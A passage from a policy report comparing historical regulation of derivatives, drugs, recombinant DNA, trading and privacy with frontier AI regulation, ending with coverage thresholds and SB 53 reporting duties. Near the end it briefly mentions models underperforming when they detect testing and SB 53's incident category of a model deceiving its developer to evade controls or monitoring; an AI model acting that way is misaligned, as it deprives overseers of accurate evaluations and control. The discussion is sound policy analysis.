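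The other agencies also objected on jurisdictional grounds. The SEC argued that the CFTC could regulate swaps only by concluding that they were futures, which would put them under the CFTC's control. Born viewed the dispute as a fight over territory, because the proposed law froze her agency's rules but left the SEC and the Treasury free to write their own. Both sides had an institutional interest in their reading of the law, so their arguments alone don't show who was right.

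Congress also had to decide whom to believe. Greenspan, Rubin and Levitt agreed with one another and had far more prestige than Born, who headed a minor agency. They reasoned that the buyers were sophisticated institutions and that lenders would limit each other's risks out of self-interest. In Stanford Magazine's *Prophet and Loss*, Born recalls that over lunch Greenspan saw no need even for a law against fraud. In public, he was less certain about the market's strength. On 7 May 1998, the day of the joint statement, he said that nobody would know how vulnerable the structure was until events tested it, and that events eventually would.

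Lobbying certainly helped block the rules, but it is hard to say how much. According to *Foreword* (Born, 2011), the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the financial sector spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying in the decade before the crisis. That sum covers every issue, including mortgages and taxes. In April 1998 the industry had little need to lobby, because Treasury Secretary Rubin was already passing on its fears. He later told the commission that he had not opposed regulating derivatives, but that the industry's resistance had been insurmountable.

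### Long-Term Capital Management

The test Greenspan had predicted came within five months. Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for very wealthy clients. It used mathematical models to find small price differences and borrowed heavily to profit from them. When investors around the world sold risky assets in August 1998, prices moved against the fund, and by the end of the month it had lost half its capital.

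Born described the position of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management to Congress on 1 October in testimony for the CFTC (1998). According to press reports, the fund had under $1 billion in capital on 23 September, against securities worth as much as $125 billion and derivatives with a notional value of $1.25 trillion. The CFTC received daily reports on the fund's positions on American futures exchanges, where it was paying its margin in full, but no federal agency received reports on its private swaps. The fund reportedly refused to pay its swap partners any initial margin, and they did not know how much it had borrowed from others.

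The same fund was therefore visible in one market and hidden in the other. In *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management*, Greenspan (1998) agreed that creditors had probably underestimated the size of its bets. These creditors included some of the most sophisticated banks in the world, so this was evidence against his view that lenders would restrain one another.

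William McDonough, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Congress he had judged that a disorderly collapse posed unacceptable risks to the American economy (McDonough, 1998). His officials brought together the creditors, who put about $3.6 billion into the fund in exchange for 90% of it, without any government money.

The rescue's success is one reason the near-failure changed so little. No bank collapsed and no taxpayer lost money, so there were no victims to demand a new law. Greenspan told Congress it was remarkable how few such episodes there had been in five years. He blamed the creditors for failing to test how much they could lose, and recommended supervising the banks that lent to hedge funds rather than the funds themselves, which could easily move abroad. Born, by contrast, called the episode a wake-up call. The facts fit both views, because nobody could tell from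 one rescue whether the next would work. In June 1999 the Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* reported that economists disagreed even about the existence of systemic risk, the danger that one firm's failure spreads through the financial system.

Within about a week of the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, congressional negotiators attached the ban on new CFTC swap rules to a farm spending bill. The public could still comment on the concept release, because the CFTC (1998) had extended its deadline to 13 October. The ban became law that month and lasted until 30 March 1999. Born objected that it would restrict the only federal agency with authority over such funds.

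### From a pause to a permanent exemption

Congress left the longer-term question to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. Three of these four institutions had already opposed Born. The group's first report, in the spring of 1999, covered hedge funds and proposed modest changes. While officials were drafting it, the White House economist Douglas Elmendorf suggested blaming financial innovation for outgrowing the old rules. In a memo later published by the Project On Government Oversight, he wrote that he was unsure how much this explained, but that it "absolves us of regulating badly in the past".

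Born left the CFTC in June 1999. In November her successor joined the group's other three members in recommending that many financial derivatives be excluded from the agency's oversight. The group's findings were described as unanimous at a later U.S. Senate hearing.

In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which largely followed this advice. The Act turned a six-month pause for study into a permanent exemption by removing most over-the-counter derivatives between sophisticated parties from the CFTC's jurisdiction. It also overrode state gambling laws that might have made some of these contracts void. The Act also had benefits, since it settled the dispute over enforceability and allowed clearing houses to handle swaps, which the 1993 exemption had not. However, it made clearing voluntary and created no general duty to report positions.

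### The crisis and its disputed causes

American International Group (AIG), an insurer, ended up in the same position as Bank C in the earlier example. It sold $79 billion of credit default swaps on risky mortgage securities and set aside no capital because it believed it would never have to pay. Customers asked for no initial margin because AIG had an excellent credit rating. When the securities lost value, the customers demanded collateral that AIG did not have. The government rescued AIG in September 2008 and eventually committed more than $180 billion.

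The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed many of the requirements considered in the concept release. Standard swaps had to go through clearing houses, and dealers had to register, hold capital and report their contracts to central databases.

| Date | Stage | Notional amount, over-the-counter derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | Concept release | $72 trillion |
| December 1998 | After the hedge fund rescue and the moratorium | $80 trillion |
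| December 1999 | After the Working Group's second report | $88 trillion |
| December 2000 | Commodity Futures Modernization Act | $95 trillion |
| June 2008 | Three months before the AIG rescue | $673 trillion |
| June 2010 | Just before the Dodd-Frank Act | $583 trillion |

The bank began this half-yearly series with the June 1998 figure, after the argument had started. Summers was still citing estimates of around $26 trillion that summer. The bank's series counted more kinds of contract, which explains some of the difference, but senior officials were clearly debating a market whose size they did not know.

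The market grew by about 12% a year between June 1998 and the 2000 Act, and by about 30% a year from then until its peak. This fits the theory that deregulation encouraged growth, although low interest rates and the housing boom would have increased demand anyway.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, split along party lines in 2011. Its majority of six called the 2000 Act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". According to Born, one of the six, the majority found that credit default swaps reassured investors and so increased demand for bad mortgages. It also found that dealers used the swaps to build securities that were pure bets on other people's mortgages, which multiplied the losses, and that when firms began to fail, nobody knew who owed what to whom, which made the panic worse.

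Four commissioners dissented. Three of them, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, listed ten causes of the crisis, beginning with a worldwide credit bubble. The list includes the danger that one firm's failure would spread to its trading partners, but not the deregulation of derivatives. They stressed that banks had also failed in European countries with different rules. In a separate dissent, Peter Wallison blamed American housing policy and argued that AIG was the only company known to have failed because of credit default swaps.

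The European failures weaken any claim that one American law caused the crisis. They are less helpful in judging the role of derivatives, because European banks were among AIG's largest customers. The bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, in September 2008 gives Wallison's point some support. Traders feared that sellers of protection on Lehman's debt might owe as much as $400 billion. The company that kept the records of these contracts counted $72 billion of them, and once it had offset what each firm owed against what it was owed, only about $5.2 billion changed hands. Lloyd Blankfein, the head of Goldman Sachs, told the commission that there had been no derivatives crisis as such. City Journal, published by a free-market think tank, objected that sellers paid only after the government had promised to prevent further collapses.

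The Lehman figures also partly support the majority, because if the contracts were mostly harmless, much of the fear in September 2008 came from ignorance, and a public count of positions would have reduced it. This argument for Born's questions is better supported than the broader claim that derivatives caused the crisis.

### Would the questions have led to useful rules?

Credit default swaps were a small part of the market in 1998, and the concept release was mainly about interest-rate and currency swaps. Industry surveys from the late 1990s put all credit derivatives at a few hundred billion dollars, around 1% of the market or less. Credit default swaps grew to $6.4 trillion by the end of 2004 and $58.2 trillion three years later, according to official statistics.

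A CFTC rule requiring reports on all swaps could still have covered credit default swaps as they multiplied, without anyone having to predict their growth. The 1993 exemption defined swaps broadly enough to include "any other similar agreement", and both Summers and Hawke named credit derivatives among the contracts that the release put in doubt. By 2006 a regulator who read the reports might have noticed that one insurer was selling protection on mortgages and buying almost none.

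It is doubtful that this would have happened. The CFTC had studied the market in 1993 and found no need for fundamental change, and Born insisted that she had no particular result in mind. She left office a year after the release, and her successor favoured the exemption. The CFTC's legal authority over credit derivatives was also weak, because some might have counted as futures that it could neither permit nor regulate. Clearing would probably not have applied to the contracts that ruined AIG, because the CFTC expected clearing houses to handle only standard products with readily available prices, and AIG's swaps covered complicated securities that were hard to value. A rule requiring initial margin on every swap would have helped much more, but AIG ran much of this business from London and might have avoided an American rule.

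Information alone would not have been enough. AIG already had a federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which did not recognize the danger in time. The Federal Reserve had reports of reckless mortgage lending and the authority to restrict it, but chose not to. Born's questions could plausibly have led to, at most, a record of who owed what and perhaps a smaller AIG, but they would not have prevented the housing bubble.

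Her case is also famous because the market later failed. Officials have warned about other innovations that turned out to be harmless, and few people remember those warnings. Her case is therefore weak evidence of how often such warnings are right.

### What carries over to AI

The 1998 dispute is most useful to an AI regulator as an example of how a demand for evidence can prevent that evidence from being collected. Opponents of the release said there was no evidence of a problem, then stopped the agency that was trying to look for it. Frontier developers likewise hold most of the evidence about their models, and opponents of a reporting duty can raise some of the same objections today (legal uncertainty, foreign competition, a lack of jurisdiction). A legislature that prefers to study the matter first can at least keep information coming in during the study, and avoid assigning the study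 only to people who have already taken a side.

The near-failure of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 also resembles the Hugging Face breach. In both cases private companies contained the damage, and the authorities learned only afterwards how large the exposure had been. Such a near-failure can be mistaken for proof that the system works. The 1998 solution also required improvised negotiations in New York. Paech contrasts the chaotic handling of Lehman Brothers with the more orderly response to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, for which officials had prepared procedures.

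The comparison with frontier AI is much weaker for what a regulator should measure. A swap is a written contract between two parties for a stated dollar amount, so a regulator can check one party's report against the other's. Opposite contracts cancel out, so a regulator can also calculate what a firm really owes. In June 2008 the $673 trillion of notional contracts had a market value of about $20 trillion, and netting each pair of firms' mutual debts reduced the exposure to about $4 trillion.

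An AI model's capabilities have no common unit. Nobody can add an ability to write malicious software to an ability to design a pathogen, and a model with strong defensive skills does not cancel out one with these abilities. There is also no counterparty whose records a regulator could check against the developer's report. A regulator can measure computing power and count running agents and reported incidents, but these are only indirect signs of danger. Initial margin has no close equivalent either, because no deposit can undo the release of a model's weights.

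Financial regulators also had a clearer goal. Paech observes that after 2008 they could at least agree on stability, whereas governments that regulate digital technology disagree about privacy, competition and free expression. Even if AI developers submitted complete reports, officials would still argue about which facts should worry them.

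## What other early and late regulation shows

Congress blocked rules for derivatives and a crisis followed, but one case cannot show whether early rules usually help. Governments have regulated some technologies only after people died, at least one before it hurt anyone, and others long after the event that prompted the rules. The cases below also differ in who knew about the danger, which affects what a regulator could have done.

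### Drugs before and after two disasters

In 1937 American law did not require companies to test a medicine before selling it. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid, so its chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company checked the flavour but not the safety, and began shipping in September. More than 100 people died, about a third of them children.

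The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that the product contained alcohol. A bill to strengthen the drug law had been before Congress since 1933. After the deaths, legislators added a requirement that companies show a new drug was safe before selling it. The bill became law in June 1938, about eight months after the FDA learned of the poisonings. Nobody had concealed the danger, since even the company did not know of it, but a simple animal test would have revealed it.

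Thalidomide, a sedative that the West German company Grünenthal began selling in 1957, was a harder test of the 1938 Act. In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States, and the FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined a month earlier. Under the Act, a drug could go on sale 60 days after the application unless the FDA objected. Kelsey found the safety data inadequate, and each time the company sent more, she declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In early 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal that linked the drug to nerve damage, and she later asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. That November a German doctor connected it with severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only a small number in the United States.

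Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects when she first objected to it. She could hold up the drug because the law required the company to prove it was safe and to give her its file. But the 1938 Act barely covered what happened before approval, and companies could hand out unapproved drugs for testing with little supervision. Richardson-Merrell had given more than two million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, and the FDA struggled to find out who had taken them. Frontier AI developers' internal deployment falls into a similar gap, because most rules apply only once a product is released.

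In July 1962 a newspaper story made Kelsey famous, and in October Congress passed amendments that required drug makers to get the FDA's explicit approval, notify it before human trials, and prove that a drug works. Senator Estes Kefauver had been campaigning for proof of effectiveness as part of an inquiry into drug prices. Requiring that proof would not have stopped thalidomide, because it worked well as a sedative.

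Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary essay, describes drug approval as mandatory experiments combined with a veto. The regulator sees trial results at roughly the same time as the company, though in less detail. Companies also have a reason to behave well because their profits depend on future approvals by the same agency. Carpenter doubts that this system would fit frontier AI without changes. A drug is an identifiable molecule from a known company, and regulators mostly know which injuries to look for. It is harder to define an AI "product", to observe who is building one, or to list what could go wrong.

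The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments harmed patients more than they helped them. The number of new chemical substances reaching the market as drugs had fallen from about 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases. Officials also have a reason to approve drugs too slowly, since the public blames them more readily for a harmful drug than for a delay.

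Part of the decline had other causes. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were lighter. They found that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in America during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If American productivity would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, the amendments cut it roughly in half, which is a large effect but much smaller than the sixfold fall suggests. Some of the missing drugs would also have been useless. When the FDA applied the new standard to 3,443 products from before 1962, it eventually judged 1,051 of them ineffective, although Peltzman believed that doctors already learned from experience which drugs to avoid.

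A shortage of reviewers caused some of the delay. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more staff, and approval times fell by about half over the next decade while the standard of proof stayed the same. Peltzman was right that requiring approval delays useful drugs, but the length of the delay depends partly on the agency's budget.

### Recombinant DNA, an early rule that scientists loosened

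In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus caused tumours in some laboratory animals, and a colleague worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend some kinds of recombinant DNA work, which joins genetic material from different organisms.

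Nobody knew whether recombinant DNA research was dangerous, and the people best placed to judge were the ones who had raised the concern. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They recommended resuming most of the research, using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory and precautions that matched the estimated risk, from ordinary laboratory benches to sealed rooms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, made such precautions a condition of its grants in June 1976.

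The evidence that followed was mostly reassuring. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to become a germ that could cause an epidemic. To test the original fear, researchers exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus, and the mice almost never became infected. NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

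James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the episode as an overreaction. Even if he was right, the overreaction did fairly little harm. Research stopped for months rather than decades, and NIH could change its guidelines without a new law from Congress. The restrictions also allowed the experiments that would show whether they were necessary.

These conditions were unusually favourable because a few laboratories did the work, most of them depended on one funder, and hardly anyone yet had a commercial stake in the results. The guidelines did not bind private companies and the meeting left out biological weapons, so the episode is weak evidence about how an industry would treat a danger from deliberate misuse. A frontier developer that called for a similar pause today would risk losing customers to its rivals.

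### Electronic trading and a record that came too late

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Computers were doing much of the trading, and some shares briefly sold for a cent. Each exchange and trading firm had its own records, but no regulator had a complete set, so SEC and CFTC staff had to collect and match data from many sources. They published their main report at the end of September, almost five months later.

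American regulators concluded in a 2010 report that a large automated order to sell stock-market futures had set off that year's flash crash in an already nervous market. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house near London, with contributing to the crash by placing large futures orders that he intended to cancel. The 2010 report had not mentioned him, and a tip from outside the government helped lead investigators to him. He pleaded guilty, though economists dispute how much his orders mattered. The exchange where he traded had records of his orders all along, so the difficulty in his case was recognising the pattern.

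In July 2012 the SEC adopted a rule to create a single record of every order in American shares and options, called the Consolidated Audit Trail. It approved a detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges, which had to run the system, chose a contractor that missed its deadlines, and replaced it in 2019. Brokers began reporting in 2020, and the last reporting duties took effect in 2024, 14 years after the crash. Brokers and civil-liberties groups objected to the cost and to a database of investors' personal details, and in 2025 the SEC stopped requiring some of those details. The audit trail still leaves out futures, where the fall began, because the CFTC regulates them.

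By contrast, the SEC took only five weeks to approve automatic trading pauses for large companies' shares after a sudden price move. A pause works whatever caused the move, so regulators did not have to finish their investigation first. They took much longer to get a usable record of the market, because hundreds of firms had to change their systems.

### Online privacy and regulatory debt

American lawmakers discussed computer databases long before most people used a computer. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) begins its history in 1965, when the Johnson administration proposed merging federal records into one database. The proposal failed after witnesses and legislators warned about privacy. In 1973 a government advisory committee recommended that nobody keep secret databases, that people be able to see and correct their own records,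 and that organisations use data only for the purpose they collected it for. Congress wrote these principles into the Privacy Act of 1974, but applied them only to federal agencies.

Later laws were narrow. The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, for example, followed a reporter's discovery of Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork's video rentals. When the internet became commercial, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its general power to punish unfair or deceptive practices. It could often act only when a company broke its own privacy promises, so companies that promised little faced little risk of enforcement. A columnist in The National who worked in technology and news media around that time recalls that the industry largely regulated itself because it was changing too quickly for rigid rules. In 2000 the FTC asked Congress for a privacy law covering commercial websites, but Congress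 did not pass one.

Ramzanali and Lenhart call the result "regulatory debt". They take the term from software, where engineers who rush a release accumulate shortcuts that make every later change harder. A government accumulates regulatory debt when it handles a new technology with laws written for other purposes and industries. Ramzanali and Lenhart think AI adds to the debt because developers train models on data from markets that Congress never properly regulated.

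The idea is useful because it explains how many reasonable small decisions can leave a regulator with poor tools. It is less convincing as a measurement, since nobody has calculated the "interest". Ramzanali and Lenhart also say that companies were left out of the privacy principles because of a wave of deregulation that began under President Carter, but he took office in 1977, three years after the Privacy Act. Deregulation better explains the narrow laws that came later.

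Europe provides a partial comparison, because the EU adopted a general data protection law in 1995 and a stricter one in 2016. People there have rights that most Americans lack, yet companies track them online too. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the stricter law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps may have threatened privacy, but probably not all of them did. An early general law would have reduced the American debt, but it would also have done some harm.

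### How often early warnings prove false

The drug and privacy cases make early action look wise, but critics of precaution can point to a long list of feared harms that never occurred. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) includes a systematic review of such claims, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation of a health or environmental risk.

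They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if authorities had imposed measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (a probability of at least 67%) that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied first on reviews by international bodies, then on national ones, and used individual studies only when no official review existed. Their list divides as follows.

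| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Confirmed false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

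The four confirmed cases have little in common. In one, the US Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra maize in 1971 because it expected a plant disease to devastate the harvest again, but the damage was much smaller. In another, the government required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 after it caused cancer in rats. Scientists now generally think the mechanism behind those cancers is irrelevant to humans. In a third, the FDA resisted food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation, for years after evidence had accumulated that irradiated food was safe to eat.

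The fourth mistake, the American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976, injured people. Early that year a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The government suspended the programme because the disease was several times more common among vaccinated people.

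One member of the vaccine advisory committee had suggested producing the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. The committee never properly discussed this, and some officials thought distribution would take too long once an epidemic had begun. Hansen and Tickner consider the decision to vaccinate defensible on the evidence available at the time, but recommend giving dissenting opinions more attention.

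In their 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. Cox had already criticised an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). Cox mainly objects that the study's criteria label uncertain risks as real even when nobody has shown harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proof of a cause. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they stand by their main finding.

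The definition also excludes some harmful mistakes. In a commentary published by Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, a group critical of the agency, pointed out that an alarm that led to no regulation could not count as a false positive. During the vaccine scare, for example, British parents vaccinated fewer children even though health authorities continued to recommend the vaccine. (The commentary wrongly claims that the chapter treats the vaccine's safety as undecided.) The Washington Times (2004) recalled another alarm, over computer screens, which began with clusters of birth defects among the babies of women who used them early in pregnancy and lasted until several large studies found no connection. Hansen and Tickner put this case among those where critics had defined the risk too narrowly. That may be fair to other complaints about screens, but it hides the fact that the original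 alarm was false.

The review is good evidence that critics of regulation exaggerate the number of needless rules, but it cannot show how often an early warning is right. Its 4 false alarms out of 88 cases would be a rate of 5%, but a third of the cases remain undecided, and if all of them proved harmless, the total would be 36. More importantly, the 88 are cases that critics had complained about, and nobody knows how many other warnings people made in the same period.

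Greiner (2023), in *Regulatorisch falsch positive Entscheidungen*, a presentation from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, compares regulators' judgements to medical tests. If P is the share of suspected dangers that are real, Se the share of real dangers that an assessment catches, and Sp the share of harmless cases that it clears, then the proportion of alarms that are false is

(1 − Sp)(1 − P) / [Se × P + (1 − Sp)(1 − P)]

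Suppose an assessment catches 99% of real dangers and clears 80% of harmless cases, values Greiner uses. If 5% of suspected dangers are real, about 79% of the alarms are false. A regulator may still be right to act on them, because an alarm raises the probability of danger from 5% to about 21%. That is enough to justify the cheap rule in the earlier worked example, but not the one that cost ten times as much.

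### Why disasters make unrepresentative lessons

People study a regulatory failure because harm followed. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, contained only case studies of dangers that governments had been slow to address. Its editors invited industry representatives to suggest examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. Someone who read only that volume would conclude that warnings are nearly always right. The volume did acknowledge that officials sometimes could not have foreseen the consequences of inaction.

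Successful early rules are also hard to recognise. If the NIH guidelines had prevented an outbreak, the world would look much as it does now, and sceptics could still call them unnecessary. The sceptical view is more plausible only because researchers carried out the 1977 review and the mouse experiments. The guidelines arguably meet the definition of a false positive, but they are not on the list of 88, which does include genetically modified organisms.

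A fairer method would be to record every serious warning made in a given year, before anyone knows the outcome, and check all of them decades later. A regulator could start such a record for AI now, although the results would come too late to guide the first rules.

The best-known use of history in AI policy has the same bias. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a frontier AI bill and asked a group of experts for advice. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025, after receiving public comments on a March draft (Governor of California, 2025). Its historical analogies include tobacco, climate change and the internet (Fisher Phillips, *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*). Tobacco and oil companies had evidence of harm and misrepresented it in public. The internet's early designers made technical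 choices that became difficult to change once people depended on them.

All three cases ended in harm, but the lesson the experts drew does not depend on how often warnings are right. *California Reframes AI Regulations* summarises their advice to use many kinds of evidence, including simulations and historical experience, so that interested parties find it harder to distort the facts. Under the motto "trust but verify", they recommended more disclosure, outside audits and reporting of harmful events.

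### Patterns across the cases

| Case | What was hidden | Who knew | What prompted action | Time to act | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide, 1937 | A poisonous solvent | Nobody at the company, which had not tested it | More than 100 deaths | 8 months | Companies had to show safety before sale |
| Thalidomide, 1960–62 | Nerve damage and birth defects | The maker had early reports of nerve damage | Press coverage of a narrow escape | 3 months | Proof of effectiveness, but fewer new drugs |
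| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Whether altered bacteria could spread disease | Nobody | A warning from the researchers | 2 years | NIH loosened the rules from 1978 |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Whether the virus would spread | Nobody | An outbreak at one army base | 2 months | Injuries from the vaccine and no epidemic |
| Electronic trading, 2010 | Who had placed which orders | Each firm and exchange knew its own part | A sudden crash | 5 weeks for pauses, 14 years for the full record | Better records, but not of futures |
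| Online privacy, from 1965 | What companies collected and shared | The companies | Separate scandals | No general federal law | Narrow laws and case-by-case enforcement |

The selection problem makes these cases unreliable for estimating how often warnings are right, but it matters less for studying how rules work. Regulators did best when they had access to information before the alarm. Kelsey could question Richardson-Merrell because an older law required the company to submit its application for review. The SEC took 14 years to complete a record it didn't have on the day of the crash.

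Legislators moved fastest when a visible event occurred and someone had already drafted a bill. That bill may have been written for a different problem, as Kefauver's was. People who want a good AI law after the next incident therefore need to draft it beforehand and decide which hidden facts it should require to be disclosed.

The harm from a mistaken early rule depended largely on how easily officials could undo the rule. NIH began loosening its DNA guidelines after about two and a half years, because it had advisers who reviewed them and the authority to change them. Saccharin carried its warning label for 23 years. Officials could stop the swine flu vaccinations but not reverse the injuries.

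## Choosing whom to cover and what they must report

A law that makes companies disclose what they know must first define which companies it covers. Legislators want to cover the companies that create the most danger, but nobody can measure danger directly, so they choose a proxy they can measure. They then set a coverage threshold, the level of that proxy above which the law applies.

### Training compute

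The most common proxy is the amount of computation used to train a model. Engineers estimate it as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ that California and New York use, so EU law could classify the model as posing "systemic risk" while the two states' laws don't cover it.

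A developer can calculate this number before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. But the number is a poor guide to risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no finding in machine learning research links 10²⁶ operations to catastrophic danger. Supporters of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, defended the figure as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. Around the time Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which got much of its ability from the computation it used while answering a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, even though it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

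Training is also hard to define. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run from a saved copy, and a law must specify whether that computation counts. California's law includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, but doesn't address these two cases. A developer near the threshold has an incentive to choose whichever interpretation keeps it under.

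Compute thresholds go out of date quickly. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continues, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could match one trained with 10²⁶ about 27 months earlier. A fixed threshold will therefore miss some models that matter. It will also cover some that no longer matter much, because cheaper chips let companies well behind the frontier train models above the threshold.

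The European Commission can adjust its threshold without a new law. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

### Revenue, spending and tested ability

California and New York reserve most of their duties for "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue threshold spares start-ups, but it indicates whether a company can afford to comply, not how dangerous its models are. A new laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product could train the most capable model in the world without counting as large. A company whose annual revenue passes $500 million for the first time is also exempt from the heavier duties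 until the following year.

New York originally based coverage on spending rather than revenue. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the bill that the legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models. It also covered some models made by distillation, in which developers use a larger model to train a smaller one. The spending test would have covered a laboratory that spent this much but had no sales. An amendment replaced the spending test with a revenue test, which brought New York's law closer to California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The amended text no longer mentions distillation.

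Dollar thresholds go out of date more slowly than compute thresholds. Inflation and growth still gradually push more companies over them, and cheaper training methods can let a developer fall below a spending threshold even as its models improve.

Legislators could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous ability in a test, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. This proxy is the closest to the actual risk, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it. A developer could avoid the duty by testing carelessly, and a model may perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They also expect these properties to emerge during training, when assessing them is hardest. Tests also become outdated as models improve.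 Test results are more useful for deciding what a company must do once the law covers it.

### Covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose covering companies instead of models. Their entity-based regulation would apply to any company whose annual spending on AI research or computation exceeds a set amount. American regulators already work this way in banking and insurance, where risky products change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, so a regulator could know all of them.

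The proposal suits opaque systems because the duties would apply to everything the company does, including work on models it never releases. A regulator could ask about the attack on Hugging Face without first establishing how much computation went into OpenAI's research model. The duties could also cover risks that have little to do with any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems.

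A company-level threshold does not cover a small firm that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model, or anyone who modifies downloaded weights. Companies could also book research spending under another heading or move it to a subsidiary, so the law would need to count affiliates, as California's does. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that this should be the only kind of AI rule.

Reporting costs companies little, so a legislature can reasonably cover somewhat more of them than necessary. A spending threshold, combined with a power to add named developers that fall below it, would leave fewer gaps than any single proxy.

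### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how they test for catastrophic risks, when they add safeguards, how they protect unreleased weights and how they manage the risks of internal deployment. Developers are legally required to follow their own frameworks. This gives the frameworks some force, but it also rewards vague commitments, which are harder to break.

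Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer must also summarise its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. For internal deployment, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Officials learn from these summaries what the company concluded but not how it ran the tests.

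All frontier developers, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident". The law recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

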